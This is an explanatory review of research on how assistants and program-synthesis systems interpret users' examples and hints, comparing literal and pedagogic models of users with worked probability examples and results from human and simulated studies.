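Pu and colleagues tested whether a system that infers programs from examples does better if it considers why the user picked each example. They asked 48 people to get two robots to reproduce patterns of coloured chickens and pigs on a seven-by-seven grid by placing a few symbols. There were 17,976 possible programs for drawing the patterns, and the first robot treated all those that fitted the symbols as equally likely. The second assumed that the user had chosen the symbols to teach a robot like the first. People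 needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the second robot, and 77% found it easier to work with.

Some participants said that this robot could work out the size of a pattern from its opposite corners, while the other robot needed extra symbols to mark where the pattern stopped. Corners were also the best choice in the rectangle game. Nobody had programmed the robot to look for corners or trained it on human examples.

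Three later studies measured how often real users successfully conveyed a regular expression to a system. In each, users saw the system's guess after every example and didn't know which system was which. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) used 350 patterns of zeros and ones. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) extended this to 3,500.

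In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) wanted a system that could handle more realistic patterns, which are too numerous to list. They had one neural network propose examples and another propose patterns that fitted them. They kept the examples that best singled out the right pattern, retrained both networks on these, and repeated the process. The resulting system can interpret a pattern such as "a 4 followed by at least two As". A user who wanted to allow a single A would probably have given 4A as an example.

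| Study | Real users | Possible patterns | Success with literal system | Success with pedagogic system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaithilingam and colleagues, matching examples only | 15 | 350 | 48% | 95% |
| Vaithilingam and colleagues, matching and non-matching examples | 15 | 350 | 97% | 98% |
| Vaduguru and colleagues | 11 | Too many to list | 43% | 66% |
| Pu and colleagues | 8 | 3,500 | 66% | 94% |

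The gains are large, but they depend on what the pedagogic systems were compared with. The literal systems with 350 and 3,500 patterns assumed weak sampling. In the archive example, an assistant that assumes weak sampling has to pick a rule at random after seeing an invoice. If the user shows an invoice one time in four when all PDFs belong, this assistant is right 11/16 of the time. An assistant that assumes teaching guesses "invoices only" and is right 7/8 of the time, but an assistant that assumes only strong sampling makes the same guess and does equally well. The simpler assumption of strong sampling might therefore be enough to produce some of the improvement in these studies.

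In a simulation from the 2020 study, Pu and colleagues compared their pedagogic robot with one that simply preferred patterns containing fewer animals. The difference was modest: the pedagogic robot needed 3.34 symbols on average and the simpler one 3.8. Vaduguru and colleagues, however, found that their pedagogic system did much better than their literal network, even though they had trained the literal network on strings drawn at random from those that fit each pattern, which is close to strong sampling.

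Testing both kinds of system on the same examples separates the effect of the system's assumption from the effect of the user's behaviour. In their 2024 study, Pu and colleagues did this with examples that people had given to the literal system in a task with 350 patterns. The literal system found the right pattern in 28% of cases, and the pedagogic system in 88%. For examples that people had given to the literal robot in the chicken-and-pig task, the figures were 64% and 75%. The pedagogic assumption helped even when users had been adapting to a literal system.

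An assistant can use a fixed ranking of programs instead of working through the recursion each time it receives a hint. Pu and colleagues prove that, for a single example, one such ranking puts the programs that fit the example in the same order as the full calculation, because those programs differ only in how well the user could have conveyed them with other examples. "All PDFs" ranks below "invoices only" whichever invoice the user points to, because pointing to a report would have conveyed "all PDFs" better.

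With one hint, reasoning about why the user chose it amounts to ranking the possible answers in a fixed order. With several hints, the best order can depend on which hints the user gave, so a fixed ranking is only an approximation. The system that reached 94% used a fixed ranking. In the replays, such rankings ran more than a hundred times faster than the full calculation.

The full calculation is not always the best model of real users. In *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022) built a faster system that divides a program into parts and reasons about the user's choice for each part separately. It did better than the exact version on examples from real people. They suggest that people may also think about the parts separately.

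### When the assumption helps

Assuming that the user is teaching helps most when there are few hints. In the study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, systems with and without this assumption were almost equally successful when users could also give strings that did not match, because users could use these to correct a wrong guess.

The pedagogic system still saved users effort. They needed a median of two examples with it and five with the literal system, and some found non-matching strings harder to think of than matching ones. Five users blamed themselves when the literal system failed to find a pattern, although all five taught the same pattern to the pedagogic system.

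An assistant can also resolve the ambiguity by asking questions. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to propose programs, chooses an input whose output would best tell them apart, and asks for the correct output. The system interprets each answer literally, which makes sense because the user didn't choose the input. The method improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over an agent that relied on the language model alone, and used up to 10.5 fewer examples. The answers in these tests came from the target program rather than from a person.

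Most of the successful systems also had a short list of things the user could want. The original method for solving the cooperative game considers every possible assignment of human actions to recipes, and the number of assignments grows exponentially with the number of recipes. In games with two ingredients, Malik and colleagues took about four seconds to find a solution with two recipes and more than six minutes with three. With four recipes, the computer ran out of memory.

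One method handled six recipes in a third of a second by computing the human's best action directly from the robot's plan. But someone still has to supply the recipes. The neural network that Vaduguru and colleagues trained doesn't need a complete list, but the patterns in its tests came from known templates, and the researchers left out the longest ones.

Finally, the researchers gave nearly all the users in these studies a target and asked them to communicate it. In the chicken-and-pig task, they even told users to place a few symbols strategically. The main exception is the Do group in the gridworld, whose members were only trying to earn points and gave less informative demonstrations. Someone who hands an assistant a file in the middle of other work may be more like the Do group, and may also be less sure of the goal than participants who could see it on the screen.

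## What if the user was not teaching at all?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give an example much like the earlier one with the white and orange routes. A robot knows that people may walk on the pavement, but not whether they may walk on the grass. In this example, a user who is teaching always crosses the grass if it is allowed, so when someone takes the pavement, a robot that assumes the user is teaching becomes certain that the grass is off limits. If the person was just walking to the goal, the robot should have been only 2/3 sure, and it may then avoid grass it was allowed to cross.

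The opposite mistake is to treat a user who is teaching as a literal one. The robot is then only 2/3 sure when it could have been certain. Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse, because designers often won't know which kind of user a robot will meet.

### Ranking the four pairings

Write H0 for a literal user, H1 for a teaching user, R0 for a literal assistant and R1 for a pedagogic assistant. U(H, R) is the payoff that a user and an assistant share. It could measure how accurate the assistant's conclusion is, or how well its later actions turn out. Milli and Dragan prove that, whatever the task, the four pairings rank as follows:

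U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

A literal assistant with a teaching user therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic assistant with a literal user.

The proof uses two definitions. An assistant's *best response* to a user is a way of acting that no other assistant could improve on with that user. A user's *improving response* to an assistant is a way of behaving that earns at least as much with that assistant as the user's previous behaviour did. R0 is the best response to H0, H1 is an improving response to R0, and R1 is the best response to H1. The ranking follows in three steps:

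1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because no assistant does better than R1 with a teaching user.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because a user who starts teaching does at least as well with R0 as before.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because no assistant does better than R0 with a literal user.

The proof only requires people to do no worse when teaching than they would by acting literally, so they don't have to teach well. It also applies to deeper reasoning, where any two neighbouring rounds of the recursion replace "literal" and "teaching".

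We can check the ranking on the archive example. R0 and R1 make the same guess after an invoice and differ only in confidence, so we need a payoff that depends on confidence. We can use the natural logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the true rule, which is 0 when the assistant is certain of the truth and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. With this payoff, an assistant does best by reporting the correct posterior for the user it faces.

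After an invoice, R0 gives "invoices only" a probability of 2/3 and R1 gives it 4/5. After a report, both give "all PDFs" a probability of 1 and score 0. A literal user who wants all PDFs shows an invoice half the time, and a teaching user with α at 1 shows one a quarter of the time. The two rules are equally common, so the last column is the average of the two before it.

| User | Assistant | Score when user wants only invoices | Score when user wants all PDFs | Average |
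|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pedagogic | ln(4/5) | 1/4 × ln(1/5) | −0.313 |
| Teaching | Literal | ln(2/3) | 1/4 × ln(1/3) | −0.340 |
| Literal | Literal | ln(2/3) | 1/2 × ln(1/3) | −0.477 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | ln(4/5) | 1/2 × ln(1/5) | −0.514 |

### How many users have to teach?

Milli and Dragan conclude from the ranking that literal interpretation is the more robust choice. Their main comparison is between the two mismatched pairings, which score −0.340 and −0.514 in the archive. But these pairings differ in both user and assistant. Of the 0.174 gap, 0.137 arises because a teaching user gives better hints, and only 0.037 because the pedagogic assistant misreads a literal user. A designer usually chooses the assistant, not the user, so it is more useful to compare assistants with the same user.

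Switching from the literal to the pedagogic assistant gains 0.027 with a teaching user and loses 0.037 with a literal user, so the pedagogic assistant does better on average only if more than about 57% of users teach. Milli and Dragan do not calculate this threshold. They prove that the pedagogic assistant does no worse than the literal one with users who teach as it expects, and no better with literal users. Their theorem does not determine the threshold because the sizes of the gain and the loss depend on the task.

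The threshold also depends on how strongly the assistant expects users to favour clear hints. If teaching users have an α of 3 and the assistant knows this, seeing an invoice makes it 28/29 sure of "invoices only", and it does better than the literal assistant only if more than about 73% of users teach. An assistant that follows the recursion to its limit would need every user to follow the code, because a single invoice from someone who wanted all PDFs would give it a score of minus infinity.

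A different payoff gives a different threshold. Suppose the assistant scores 1 for archiving the right files and 0 for archiving the wrong ones, and loses 0.25 if it asks the user which rule is right. It should ask whenever its confidence is below 3/4. After an invoice, the literal assistant asks and the pedagogic assistant goes ahead. Going ahead is better if more than two thirds of users teach. If asking loses 0.30 instead, going ahead is better if more than 29% of users teach. So when the penalty for asking is small, an assistant needs good evidence that its users are teaching before it skips the question.

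### When real people gave the demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on demonstrations from sixty people who had played Ho and colleagues' tile game. Some played only for points, while others knew that a learner would be watching. For each demonstration, a robot started by assigning equal probability to the eight possible sets of rewards, updated the probabilities after every move, and guessed the most likely set.

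The literal robot assumed that people usually make the moves that earn the most points. The pedagogic robot assumed that people also value any move that makes the literal robot more confident in the right rewards. Both robots used settings that Ho and colleagues had already chosen to match how people behaved in the game.

With simulated users who behaved exactly as the teaching model predicts, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal one. With real people, the literal robot did at least as well, whether they were only playing or had been asked to teach. For those asked to teach, the difference was not statistically significant, so the literal robot may be no better with them. Still, asking people to teach was not enough to make the pedagogic robot more accurate than the literal one.

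The pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only playing than the literal robot was with people who were teaching, as the ranking predicts. The surprising result concerns step 1 of the proof, which assumes that the pedagogic robot is the best response to the people it meets. It was actually the best response to a model of those people that was wrong in some way.

Milli and Dragan first guessed that some of the people asked to teach had acted literally. The teaching model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who were only playing. When they simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

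They also tried a model in which each person switches between the two styles from move to move. An equal mixture fitted the group as a whole best, and even a mixture with 1% of one style fitted far better than either pure model. The pedagogic robot was 97% accurate with simulated people who all used the equal mixture. But the best mixture varied widely between individuals, and when the simulation included this variation, accuracy fell to 90% again.

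This explains only part of the result. In the simulations, the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one at 90%, but with real people it was no better. People must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that neither mixture captures. Milli and Dragan think the strongest reason to prefer a literal robot is that it is robust to such unknown departures.

A user who wants all PDFs archived may plan to teach this by showing an invoice first and then a report. The two hints work very well together, but an assistant that expects the single best hint will become 80% sure of "invoices only" after the first one, and may start archiving before it sees the second. So it is not enough for most users to be teaching if they don't also teach in roughly the way the assistant expects.

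The evidence comes from one small game and one model of teaching, so it doesn't establish that literal assistants are better in general. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could focus on making robots easier to teach. A simpler robot might be better if people could more easily predict what it would learn from them.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, but its guesses about the rewards were no more accurate. That model, the even mixture, predicted the demonstrations much better than the original teaching model did.

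A small example shows that a better model of how people act can make a robot's inferences worse. A person has one of two goals and takes one of three actions. The data consist of nine observations, and the robot can use either of two models.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times observed with goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times observed with goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Accurate model, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
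| Accurate model, goal 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Skewed model, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Skewed model, goal 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

We measure how well a model predicts actions by multiplying the probabilities it gave to the nine observed actions. The accurate model scores (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ and the skewed model scores (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, which is a quarter as much.

To measure how well the robot infers goals, we multiply the probabilities that it gives to the true goals after seeing the actions. Actions A and C reveal the goal under both models, so only the three observations of action B matter. The robot starts with equal belief in the two goals. With the accurate model, action B leaves it at 1/2 each time, so the score is (1/2)³, or 1/8. With the skewed model, action B gives goal 1 a probability of 1/3 and goal 2 a probability of 2/3. Goal 1 was the true one once and goal 2 twice, so the score is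 (1/3) × (2/3)², or 4/27. This is higher than 1/8, even though the skewed model is worse at predicting actions. (The paper has (2/3)³ in place of (2/3)². That is a slip, and it would reverse the comparison.)

The skewed model scores higher here partly by luck. The robot starts by treating the goals as equally likely, although goal 2 accounts for six of the nine observations, and the skewed model's error happens to offset that mistake. If the robot started with the correct proportions, the accurate model would score 4/27 and the skewed model 16/125, which is lower.

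The same thing can happen when the prior is correct, because some of what a model predicts may have nothing to do with the goal. Suppose users in the archive example always point to the top file of whichever kind they choose, and those who want all PDFs choose an invoice half the time. A model that includes this habit but wrongly assumes that users are teaching will predict the chosen file far better than a literal model that treats all five invoices as equally likely. But the file's position gives no information about which rule the user wants. After the user points to an invoice, the teaching model makes the assistant 4/5 sure of "invoices only", while the literal model gives the correct figure of 2/3.

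Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, found a similar gap between predicting people and helping them. They trained assistants to help build houses in the game Minecraft when the assistants didn't know what the finished house should look like. The assistants practised with simulated people, and the researchers compared eight models for simulating them.

The models that best predicted real players' actions had learned to imitate recorded play. But their small errors accumulated, and when building alone they completed at most 71% of a house in twenty minutes, compared with 95% for real players. Models that combined imitation with planning predicted individual actions slightly less accurately, but they built at a more human pace and produced the best assistants. Accuracy still mattered. The models that assumed people choose nearly optimal actions were by far the worst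 at predicting what players did, and they finished houses much faster than any real player.

Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant also learned from corrections, although nobody had given it a formula for teaching. When it built walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks itself. A designer can therefore train an assistant on how people behave without first deciding whether they are being literal or teaching.

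Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about improving models of people. They do prove that in tasks with continuous actions, a model can be almost exactly right about a person and still lead to a badly wrong conclusion about what the person wants, but this happens only if the person deviates from the model at exactly the actions the robot happens to see.

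They then prove that, under a further assumption, the expected error about the person's goal is at most a constant times the error in the model. The assumption is roughly that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward increases, it doesn't become more attractive as that reward increases further. They test this in a game about landing a spacecraft, using a simulated player trained to imitate ten people. The robot's estimate of where the player was trying to land improved as its model came closer to the player's behaviour.

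This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan. Hong and colleagues limit how large the error can be, and lowering that limit doesn't guarantee that each improvement to the model reduces the error itself. They also assume that the demonstrations point to a single goal, whereas one invoice is consistent with two rules.

*Human irrationality* (2021) provides evidence that the mismatch often matters more than the behaviour itself. In simulations, how well a robot inferred people's goals depended more on whether it accounted for their irrational habits than on the habits themselves. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A robot that assumes the person saw both will conclude that they don't care much for the larger reward. A pedagogic assistant makes a similar mistake with a literal user when it assumes the user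 considered showing a report and decided against it.

### Can the user correct the assistant?

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) replies to Milli and Dragan that pedagogic robots give people more control, even if the robots' models of those people are inaccurate. In its example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. They have already placed two blocks, one on top of the other. The tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side.

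Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out only 20% sure of this. The person puts a block at the side. A literal robot treats this move as twice as likely if the person wants the wide shape as if they want the tall one, the same ratio as for the invoice under strong sampling. Its belief in the wide shape rises only to 1/3, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that they wanted the tall shape, so the person can't get the wide shape either way.

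A pedagogic robot takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape and a block on top to mean the tall one. In this game, people lose nothing by starting with the block that signals their goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in games with this property, a single round of teaching is enough to get the best possible result, provided that the person reliably picks the best action. The robot will then build whichever shape the person signals, no matter how strongly it expected the other.

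But people benefit from this control only if they use the signals. A literal user who wants the tall shape puts the block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then builds the wrong shape. If 20% of users want the wide shape and no one teaches, the pedagogic robot gets 40% of the shapes wrong and the literal robot gets 20% wrong. If everyone teaches, the pedagogic robot makes no mistakes and the literal robot still gets 20% wrong, and the two do equally well if half the users teach. If only 10% of users want the wide shape, 78% of users have to teach before the pedagogic robot does better.

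Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support their argument with proofs and simulations rather than tests with people. They identify a real weakness of literal robots, which can be impossible to correct within the few moves available. Whether pedagogic robots are easier to correct in practice depends on whether people discover the signals, perhaps after the robot builds the wrong shape once or twice.

### Evidence from other tasks

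In the replays by Pu and colleagues, pedagogic systems did better than literal ones even with examples that people had given to a literal system. This is consistent with the ranking, because step 3 of the proof applies only if the literal assistant is the best response to its users. The literal systems in the replays assumed weak sampling, but the people were trying to communicate a pattern, so there was no reason to expect the literal systems to do better.

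In the archive example, an assistant that assumes weak sampling gives each rule a probability of 1/2 after an invoice. With literal users who pick at random from the files that fit, its average score is −0.520, slightly worse than the pedagogic assistant's −0.514. So a literal assistant is safer with literal users only if its assumptions about how they behave are accurate.

*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) describes a simulated game in which a speaker names an object's colour, shape or both, and a listener picks the object out from five pictures. One speaker expected the listener to take words literally and used 1.24 words on average. The other expected the listener to reason about the choice of words and used 1.09. With the terser speaker, a listener that reasoned about the speaker was right 81.2% of the time and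 a literal listener 80.5%. With the wordier speaker, the reasoning listener was right 85.6% of the time and the literal listener 85.5%.

Reasoning about the speaker therefore did no harm when the speaker wasn't relying on it. However, both speakers chose their words to be informative, so neither was a literal user. The listeners also benefited much more from the extra words than from reasoning about the speaker, which suggests that an assistant may gain more by encouraging users to be explicit.

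*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) is weaker evidence against the ranking than it first appears. In its experiments with simulated robot arms, a "pragmatic" learner identified the goal of 61% of the demonstrations from a teacher that made no effort to be clear, compared with 31% for a literal learner. Here, "pragmatic" means that the learner practised recognising its own goals from its own movements, which made it better at recognising the teacher's. It made no assumption about whether the teacher was trying to help, so it could not be wrong about that.

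*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation of an AI assistant. The study had three language models from 2025 follow written instructions for building with coloured blocks. Some instructions left out the colour or the number of blocks. When a speaker called Pia left something out, the missing detail always matched the structure the model had just built. When a speaker called Lisa did so, it matched in only four cases out of twelve. Lisa's words were still reliable, but her omissions were not hints.

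The models earned ten points for a correct structure and lost ten for a wrong one. They could ask one question per instruction, but lost five points for asking. Guessing was therefore worthwhile only if the guess would be right at least three quarters of the time. A model that had worked out the difference between the speakers would never question Pia and would question Lisa whenever she left something out.

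None of the models did this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions of either speaker. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Pia 11.75 questions and Lisa 12, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5. In a separate experiment, Bila and colleagues had the models rate their confidence after each structure. All three were less confident when Lisa left something out than when Pia did. On a four-point scale, the difference was 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. GPT-5.1's confidence differed most between the speakers, yet it kept guessing what Lisa meant when asking would have earned it more points.

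## What if the user means to help but gets it wrong?

A user who is trying to teach can still lead an assistant to the wrong conclusion. The user may leave something out, misjudge what the assistant knows, believe something false, or simplify on purpose. For example, if a user asks an assistant to correct a spreadsheet of travel expenses and points out that the dollar amounts use last year's exchange rate, that hint could mislead the assistant in any of these ways.

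### What the user left out

Some receipts may also appear in the spreadsheet twice. The assistant starts out thinking that two possibilities are equally likely: the exchange rate is the only problem, or there are duplicates too. If the user just happened to notice the exchange rate, the hint is no evidence about duplicates, so the assistant still thinks the probability of duplicates is 1/2.

If a teaching user knew about both problems but mentioned only the exchange rate, this assistant would assign the truth a probability of 1/2. If the user mentioned both, it would be certain of the truth. With α at 1, this user mentions only the exchange rate one time in three. If there were no duplicates, the user would mention only the exchange rate every time. An assistant that expects teaching and hears only about the exchange rate is therefore 3/4 sure that there are no duplicates, and a second round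 of reasoning raises this to 5/6.

This helps if the user did mention everything, because the assistant can skip a pointless search. But suppose missing the duplicates is five times as bad as having to check for them, so checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of duplicates is above 1/5. The assistant would still check after one round of reasoning, when the chance is 1/4, but not after two, when it is 1/6.

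Children make the same inference. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes. It could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection, but none of this was obvious from looking at it. The experimenter told one group that she would show them how her toy worked, then pulled out a tube to make it squeak. With a second group, she did the same but then said she had to stop and write something down. With a third, she pretended she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. A fourth group saw no squeak. She then left each child to play with the toy and work out how it worked.

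| What the experimenter did | Average playing time | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 seconds | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 180 seconds | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Squeaked the toy "by accident" | 133 seconds | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| Showed nothing | 206 seconds | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The children who had a full lesson explored and discovered less than the other three groups. All these differences were statistically significant, although the tests compared the full-lesson group with the average of the other three rather than with each one. The most informative comparison is with the group whose teacher broke off, because those children saw the same lesson but had a reason to think it was incomplete.

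A teacher who knew the toy and had enough time would have shown all four functions, leaving the children little to find. Bonawitz and colleagues deliberately held three back. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* reports a later experiment with a four-function toy, in which teaching narrowed children's exploration only when it included a demonstration. This fits the Bayesian explanation, since a teacher who demonstrates nothing hasn't picked one function over the others.

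People also leave out things that don't seem worth the effort of mentioning. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, include this in a model of teaching. In simplified form:

P(what the teacher shows) ∝ exp(α × value to the learner − cost of showing it)

Suppose that the cost term for mentioning the duplicates is 1 and that α times the value of mentioning them is 3. A user who knows about the duplicates then mentions them 88% of the time, so if the user says nothing, the assistant can be 89% sure that there are none. If α times the value is only 1, the user mentions them half the time, and the assistant can be only 67% sure. Silence is therefore better evidence against serious problems than against trivial ones.

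Bass and colleagues asked 1,024 adults to rate a cartoon teacher who had discovered some or all of a device's four functions. Two were useful (giving the time and the weather) and two were not (a beep and a "hello"). Participants gave lower ratings to teachers who left out functions they knew about, especially useful ones. Participants were more forgiving if the teacher hadn't discovered the missing functions. But they had already seen all four functions themselves, while an assistant has to interpret a hint without knowing what is missing.

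The user can often prevent the problem with a few words. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, a review of research on human teaching, argues that teachers can use language to make clear how closely a learner should follow a demonstration. In the spreadsheet example, saying "one of the problems is the exchange rate" would be enough to keep the assistant looking for others.

### A hint for a different learner

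Suppose the user wrote the note about the exchange rate for a colleague who always removes duplicates, and later forwarded it to the assistant. The user had no reason to mention duplicates to the colleague, so the assistant should go back to 1/2, even though the note is accurate and the user was trying to teach.

A user who is teaching chooses a hint for a particular learner, so anyone else who sees it can draw the same conclusions only if they started with similar beliefs. Bonawitz and colleagues tested this with another 64 preschoolers and the same toy. The experimenter taught some of the children directly, while others watched her teach another child or their own parent. A final group watched her squeak the toy because, she said, she liked the sound.

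The children who had the lesson found an average of 0.50 of the three other functions, compared with 0.75 for those who watched another child being taught, 1.00 for those who saw the experimenter amuse herself, and 1.31 for those who watched their parent being taught. The children apparently took a lesson for another child as if it were meant for them, but not a lesson for an adult. They may have paid less attention when their parent was being taught, though Bonawitz and colleagues think this unlikely because these children learned about the squeak just as well.

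A user can also misjudge an assistant when addressing it directly. In Aboody and colleagues' experiment with the machine and blocks, half the newcomers failed to learn the rule, yet none of the twenty teachers had rated their confidence below 5 out of 7. A user's confidence that a hint is clear may therefore be weak evidence that it is.

Newcomers who first saw similar machines did better mainly because fewer of them looked for the wrong kind of rule (7 rather than 45). The number who looked for the right kind but chose the wrong blocks was nearly the same (39 rather than 42). An assistant might benefit similarly from finding out what kind of rule the user has in mind before interpreting the examples, but it could still pick the wrong rule of that kind.

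Tailoring a hint to a learner can backfire. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) describes simulated teachers that watched a learner's first ten steps and then chose a demonstration for it. Teachers with an accurate model of how learners behave did better than teachers that ignored differences between learners. But teachers that wrongly assumed learners behave almost perfectly rationally did worse than one that always gave the demonstration with the best average result. Similarly, a user who misunderstands how an assistant works might help it more by giving it the explanation they would give anyone.

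People's ideas about a machine seem to affect how they communicate with it. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* discusses an experiment in which people relied more on their own point of view with a computer than with a human partner, and more with a modern computer than with an older one. A user who thinks an assistant is very capable may therefore explain less, even when the assistant has no way to work out the missing information, such as what the user told a colleague yesterday.

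### Sincere but mistaken

Suppose instead that the total in the spreadsheet is wrong. There are four possible causes, all equally likely at first, and the user says the cause is the exchange rate. If that is incorrect, the assistant needs to know whether the user made an honest mistake or was trying to mislead it.

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model this by separating what an informant knows from what the informant wants. An informant who knows the answer believes the truth, and one who doesn't believes one of the possible answers at random. The informant then chooses what to say on the basis of that belief, either to help or to mislead. In a simplified version of the model, Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, assume that helpful informants always say what they believe and unhelpful ones always say something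 else. With four possible answers, this gives:

| Informant | Chance of giving the right answer |
|---|---|
| Knows and wants to help | 1 |
| Doesn't know but wants to help | 1/4 |
| Knows and wants to mislead | 0 |
| Doesn't know but wants to mislead | 1/4 |

The last figure is 1/4 because this informant's belief is wrong three times in four, and a misleading informant with a wrong belief picks the truth as the "lie" one time in three. An ignorant informant is therefore equally likely to be right whether helping or misleading, so we can't infer the motive from accuracy alone.

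How a listener explains a wrong answer depends on what they already believed about the informant. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 0.6 chance that an informant knows the answer and, independently, a 0.6 chance that the informant wants to help. After one wrong answer, the chance that the informant wants to help falls to 1/3, and the chance that they knew the answer falls to 4/9. If the listener had started 0.9 sure that the informant wanted to help, the chance of good intent would fall only to 3/4, and the chance of knowledge would fall to 1/6. The second listener would therefore blame ignorance for the same mistake that made the first suspect the motive. A listener who considered only knowledge or only intent would explain every wrong answer the same way, as ignorance in the first case and as bad intent in the second.

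These starting values come from research on children. Shafto and colleagues fitted their model to four earlier experiments and found that 0.6 for both knowledge and helpfulness best matched the choices of four-year-olds. For three-year-olds, they kept knowledge at 0.6, and the best fit for helpfulness was 0.9.

In one experiment, a puppet looked under two cups and pointed to the one that supposedly hid a sweet. Children had heard that the puppet always lied. About 77% of four-year-olds chose the other cup, but three-year-olds still tended to follow the puppet. The younger children may have expected people to be helpful so strongly that the warning didn't change their minds, though Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that these children may not have understood the word "liar". Eaves and Shafto later applied the model to results from eleven studies covering ages from eight months to adulthood.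 They again found that reasoning about intent changed with age, while reasoning about knowledge did not change appreciably.

The distinction also determines how to use the hint. If there are only two cups, a puppet that knows where the sweet is and always lies reveals the answer, because the child can choose the other cup. But a puppet that is guessing gives no information, even if it wants to help.

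A sincere mistake does more damage when the assistant overestimates what the user knows. If there is a 60% chance that the helpful user knows why the total is wrong, the assistant should give the exchange rate a 70% chance of being the cause and each of the other three causes 10%. The odds are then 7:1 in favour of the exchange rate over duplicates. Suppose a check gives a result that is five times as likely if duplicates are the cause. The odds fall to 7:5, which is close enough to justify another check. An assistant that was 99% sure the user knew the answer would have started at 397:1 and would still favour the exchange rate by 79:1 after the same check.

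If the assistant also assumes that the user is teaching, it will compound the error by accepting the wrong cause and taking the user's silence about duplicates as evidence that there are none. Ouyang and Frank warn that mislabelled examples could be especially damaging to learners that expect helpful teachers. People in their study did make such errors, though rarely.

The model's assumption that ignorant people guess at random can also mislead an assistant, because someone with a false belief will usually repeat it. Suppose the user blames the exchange rate three times. If the assistant treats each statement as if it came from a different person with a 0.6 chance of knowing the answer, it becomes 99% sure that the exchange rate is to blame. If the user is repeating a single belief, the assistant should stay at 70%, where it was after the first statement.

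An assistant therefore needs to track what the user believes, not just which facts the user knows. In simulations, Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) found that agents with limited resources often do best by tracking only which facts another agent also knows. This saves effort, but these agents tend to make mistakes in the same cases as young children. The extra effort of tracking beliefs could be worthwhile when a user is confidently wrong about the cause of an error.

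### Hints that are not quite true

Teachers sometimes say things they know are false because the truth would be too much to take in at once. For the same reason, a user who knows the rules and wants to help might give the assistant the hint that all meals count as travel expenses, although meals with clients belong in another category.

The usual teaching model excludes such a user because it gives false hints a probability of zero. An assistant that follows this model will reject the correct rule about meals as soon as the user gives the simple version, and no later evidence can change that. If it discovers that the hint was false, it will have to conclude that the user was either ignorant or trying to mislead it.

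Ham, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Teachers Should 'Lie' to Bounded Students*, propose a model in which a helpful teacher may choose a false hint. The teacher minimises:

λ × (expected cost of the learner's mistakes) + (average change in the learner's beliefs)

In this formula, λ weights accuracy against the effort of changing one's mind. It does not measure how much the teacher cares about the learner. A small λ describes a learner who can absorb very little.

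Ham and colleagues use geometry as an example. Space might be flat, curve like the surface of a ball, or need a general theory that covers every kind of curvature. The teacher can say that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, to more, or to less. The first statement is false on the surface of a ball, but Ham and colleagues assume that some mistakes matter less than others. If space curves like a ball, the penalty is 0.5 for believing that it is flat and 2 for believing the general theory. If space is flat, the penalty for either of the other beliefs is 2.

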